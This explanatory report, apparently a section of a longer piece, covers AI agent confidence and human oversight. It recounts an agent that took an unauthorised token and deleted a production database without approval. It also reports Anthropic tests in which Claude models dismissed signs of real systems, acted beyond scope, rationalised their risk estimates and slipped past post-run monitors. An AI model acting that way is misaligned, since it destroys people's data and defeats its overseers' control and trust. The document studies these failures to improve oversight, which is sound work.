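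4. It sent a single deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
5. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest backup that Crane could recover was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (Leib, 2026). The deletion would still count as irreversible under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, because PocketOS couldn't undo it without Railway's help.

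Crane was in dispute with Cursor and Railway, and the post gives only one side. It includes the deletion command and the agent's later explanation, but none of the agent's reasoning from before the deletion. According to that explanation, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and didn't check whether the two environments shared the volume. It is unclear from the post whether they shared it or the agent chose the wrong volume. In either case, the agent was wrong about which environment it was changing, which is the fourth sense of "outside the training distribution" in the first section.

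### What doubt and permissions could have prevented

The agent could have reported a doubt at each step, and from the second step on, a control could have limited the damage even if the agent had reported nothing.

| Step | Doubt the agent could have reported | Control that needs no report |
|---|---|---|
| The credentials don't match | Which credentials are right | None needed yet |
| The agent chooses deletion | Whether the volume holds only staging data | A person's approval for every deletion |
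| It takes a token from another file | Whether it may use the token | Storing tokens where the agent can't read them |
| It sends the request | Whether the volume belongs to staging | A token that works only for domains, or only in staging |
| The backups disappear | Where the backups are | Keeping backups elsewhere |

The first step was the easiest place to stop, because the agent only needed to ask for the right credentials. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, 12% of the agent's stops were requests for missing credentials, tokens or access.

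From the second step on, a confidence report would have helped only if it gave the probability that the volume held production data, and if someone or something acted on it. A report of the agent's confidence that deleting the volume would clear the credential mismatch would not have helped, even if that confidence was justified. If the agent had logged "80% sure this is staging" and carried on, the outcome would have been the same.

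A token restricted to web domains would have blocked the deletion however confident the agent was. Separate backups would have greatly reduced the damage. Crane also asks for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person.

Permissions have limits too. The shop's agent needs permission to delete volumes, because replacing a corrupt one is an ordinary repair. Any token that grants this permission allows the deletion whether the second copy is complete or a week old. To decide whether a deletion is safe, the operator needs either a check of the second copy or a good estimate of the probability of harm.

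Written instructions gave PocketOS little protection. In its explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume through a web request isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it, but the deletion clearly went against the rule's purpose.

### Discounting signs that a system was real

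Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents gives more detailed evidence on whether models recognise their surroundings. Claude models taking cybersecurity tests had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of two of the models single pieces of evidence from the runs, out of context, and had them judge whether each came from a real system or a simulation. The researchers compared these judgments with how the models had interpreted the same evidence during their runs.

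| | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Judged real by a fresh copy | 79% | 66% |
| Treated as real during the run | 1% | 31% |
| Treated as simulated during the run | 72% | 38% |

The first comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the fresh copies a direct question, while Mythos 5 was free to ignore the matter and did so 27% of the time. The second comparison is fairer because it covers only a period when the research model was trying to work out whether the internet was real, and the evidence it saw then was mixed. Even so, a fresh copy treated more than twice as much of that evidence as real.

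Both models could therefore recognise many of the signs, but they interpreted them differently mid-task. When the researchers replayed Mythos 5's run and interrupted it with questions, its likelihood of acknowledging real-world effects peaked at about 88%, soon after it committed to a harmful plan. This fell to about 15% within the next 200 actions, and later to nearly zero. This suggests that an operator should ask the agent about its surroundings before it commits to a plan, or ask a fresh copy that sees the evidence but not the earlier reasoning.

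Mythos 5's numerical estimates were no more stable. It once put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence. By the cost rule, a 5% chance of harm justifies going ahead only if the harm would be less than 20 times as bad as the delay from asking. Even the lower figures could have been a reason to stop if the harm was serious enough.

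Expressing more doubt didn't make Mythos 5 more careful. When the researchers added signs that the system was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It took actions outside the test's boundaries about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only a flat statement that the system was live stopped the planned action every time, and in 22% of those replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

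Warnings also worked better when the model had read them more recently. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read. With one of the model's own turns in between, it worked in 55%, and with three turns in between, 40%. For the shop, a warning attached to the deletion command should therefore work better than one at the top of the agent's instructions.

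An agent can recognise that a system is real and still wrongly assume that it has permission to access it. Claude Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company, but in 75% it also said that it was authorised to access the system. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, it engaged with the system in 23% of replays, down from 69%. A more forceful note from the operator reduced this to zero.

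### A way to stop, and monitors that believe the agent

Some of the models might have stopped if the tests had given them a working way to do so. The researchers replayed the research model's run from the point where its assigned target went offline, with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model ended the task within four turns every time. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 realised it had made its task impossible and tried to abort it. It tried seven more times later in the run, but a configuration error kept the command from working. Operators should test an agent's escalation route as carefully as they test its tools.

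Monitors can fail in the same way as the checkers in the last section. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught these behaviours reliably, so not all monitors have this weakness.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, so this result doesn't show whether they would recognise a real one.

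All four incidents happened in tests where models were instructed to attack computers with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The company was also assessing its own models, often using language models to classify the results, though METR, an independent research organisation, has agreed to investigate. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an on-call agent would misread its surroundings, but they do show that a model can identify evidence correctly when asked about it separately, then explain it away during a task.

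### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports seldom cover the runs in which nothing went wrong. Nobody has counted how many agents encountered a credential mismatch that April and asked for help. Publicity also affects which failures become widely known. Leib notes that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, but an agent that silently restores a database from a stale copy may never attract attention.

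Incident reports leave out uneventful runs, so readers can't tell from them whether low confidence would have been a useful warning. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 9,500 of them with high confidence, and 100 actions cause incidents, 90 of them high-confidence. The low-confidence actions were about twice as risky, because 2% of them caused incidents, compared with 0.9% of the high-confidence ones. But someone who read only the incident reports would see high confidence in 90% of the cases and might conclude that confidence is worthless.

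Anthropic's assessment is unusual because it reports how many runs the company searched. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the incidents. A broader search of roughly 481 million found no other cases as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a meaningful failure rate, though, because the broader search deliberately included many transcripts from ordinary training and testing, where a model may never have had the opportunity to make this mistake.

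An agent's later explanation is also poor evidence of how confident it was when it acted. After the deletion, the PocketOS agent was asked why it had done this, and it replied with what Crane calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed, but a model could write the same sentence from the log alone, whether its confidence before the deletion had been 0.6 or 0.99.

Anthropic found that such answers depend heavily on how someone asks. In one exchange, Opus 4.7 gave a 95% probability that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it said that the authorisation didn't cover that system and that it should have stopped. It conceded this every time they asked that question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under normal conditions and in 27% when told that the operators wouldn't read them.

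Anthropic's first report, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. In September, the company concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. To learn how an agent's confidence relates to failure, an operator needs to record that confidence before every action, including those that turn out well.

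### How often agents stop to ask

Usage data can supply some of the uneventful cases. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the agent stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

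Anthropic suggests that the agent is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but the evidence is weak. An agent that asked questions at random in 16% of turns on hard tasks and 7% on easy ones would produce the same pattern without recognising any particular mistake. A better test would have people judge which questions were necessary, then count the serious mistakes the agent made without asking first.

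People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and in more than 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argues against rules that would require approval for every action.

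Watching an agent works if there is time to intervene, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A reasonable compromise is to require approval only for irreversible actions, which are rare enough to keep the interruptions manageable. The operator would still have to identify these actions correctly, and Waghmare and Sufi's disagreements over labels suggest that this is difficult.

Agents often get less human supervision on harder tasks. Among tool calls from Anthropic's business customers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

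### Separating confidence from risk at Google

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, require agents to log their confidence in each action they choose, along with the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered and their reasons for the choice. A separate assessment of the action's risk is based on the state of the system, including other incidents, software releases in progress and the time of day (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, *AI in SRE*).

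This matches the structure of the cost rule, which treats the probability of being right and the cost of a mistake as separate inputs. One of Google's examples is redirecting traffic away from a group of servers, which is usually low-risk but can be dangerous during a regional peak. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in that action and asking an engineer costs $50. If a mistake would cost $500 on a quiet night, the confidence threshold is 90% and the agent can go ahead. If a mistake would cost $5,000 at the peak, the threshold is 99% and the agent should ask.

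Google's diagnostic agent, AI Operator, can't change the production system directly. It sends each proposed action to a separate control program, which does a dry run, checks that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions. If the program finds a high risk score or an abnormal system state, it withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the request to an engineer. Engineers can also pause all agents' actions at once.

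Papapanagiotou and colleagues include the agent's own confidence in the record that makes decisions open to inspection, but they don't list it among these checks. This seems wise because stated confidence has performed poorly in experiments. The record could later supply the data needed to calibrate that confidence, though they publish no calibration results.

Agents gain autonomy through their record of past decisions. Google compares agents' proposed repairs with answers verified by human experts, and counts a repair as correct only if details such as the program and version to restore match exactly. AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents and needs approval for critical operations. It has handled thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often it was right.

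AI Operator escalates when it can't find the root cause or when the situation falls outside its safe operating boundaries. A new fault with familiar symptoms might trigger neither condition, because the agent would find a plausible cause and propose an approved repair. In the shop, a dry run could likewise correctly predict that the command will delete one volume without revealing that the other copy lacks a week of orders.

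Google also prepares for agents being wrong or unavailable. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter account of the same programme, Malesevic and Heiser say that agents must be able to explain which options they rejected, and that each agent needs an automated or manual backup. They see no need to replace conventional automation that already works.

### Official guidance

Government guidance is more cautious than Google's practice, especially for equipment that can injure people. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as generators, dams and water treatment plants. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used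 to make safety decisions" in these systems, because the models can be unreliable and invent plausible but false information.

The guidance doesn't rule out language models elsewhere. It expects them mostly in business systems, possibly working on data exported from the control network, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. Three of its recommendations bear directly on confidence and novelty:

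- Operators should set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people if the AI system performs badly.
- They should know how many false alarms to expect and compare that number with how often real problems occur. This is the calculation that made only one in 27 novelty alarms correct in the theory section.
- They should train staff to check AI output against other sources, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

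CISA and its partners also recommend limiting AI control of equipment without a person involved, and warn that problems can get worse before operators notice. Their guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how confident an AI system should be before it may act. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. If that happens, having the AI hand problems over to them would be of little use.

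In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and four other agencies issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which gives guidance on agents in general. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It also warns against checking permissions only once, when an agent starts up, and gives examples of overly broad permissions, such as letting an email assistant write to any inbox. The PocketOS token had a similar problem, since it was created for web domains but could also delete databases.

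According to Mondaq's legal summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, organisations following the same guidance should keep meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions and expand an agent's autonomy only as security controls mature. An agent that deletes a production volume without approval would not meet that standard, however well calibrated it was.

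### How engineers read a confidence report

Even an accurate report helps only if its reader interprets it correctly. Senja and colleagues interviewed six on-call engineers about ARGUS, whose confidence label is based on whether the agent's queries succeeded and how many background sources matched. Two found the label useful. Three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful, one of them because a high rating shown too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction".

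Much of the disagreement arose because the label rates the evidence, while the engineers who dismissed the label wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right. Several proposed that gaps in the evidence could lower the rating, but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. This would make false reassurance less likely but lead to more unnecessary checks.

All six engineers used ARGUS's diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, but all six questioned its recommended fixes. A single rating for the whole report would hide that difference. The diagnosis can also mislead. In one real incident, an automatic policy had deleted a program's image. ARGUS correctly reported that the image couldn't be downloaded, but it had no access to the AWS settings that would have shown why, and its report didn't indicate that the explanation was incomplete.

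The engineers valued ARGUS most on unfamiliar systems, where they estimated that it saved 20 to 30 minutes, compared with two to five on routine Kubernetes faults. One engineer who had joined three months earlier said that ARGUS explained an entirely unfamiliar system well enough to identify the next step. But engineers are also least able to notice a wrong diagnosis on unfamiliar systems, and a sample of six people at one company is too small to show how often their trust in ARGUS is misplaced.

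*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports controlled experiments in which people read a model's answers and explanations, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An operator should therefore have the agent express its uncertainty in the wording of its diagnosis as well as in a label beside it.

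The ARGUS engineers wanted to extend an agent's permissions gradually, starting with a list of approved commands, and none proposed full autonomy. They expected to trust the agent more after seeing a series of correct results. The busiest engineer handled about 30 incidents a month. At that rate, collecting the 29 flawless cases that support a threshold of 0.9 would take about a month, while collecting the 3,000 needed for 0.999 would take more than eight years.
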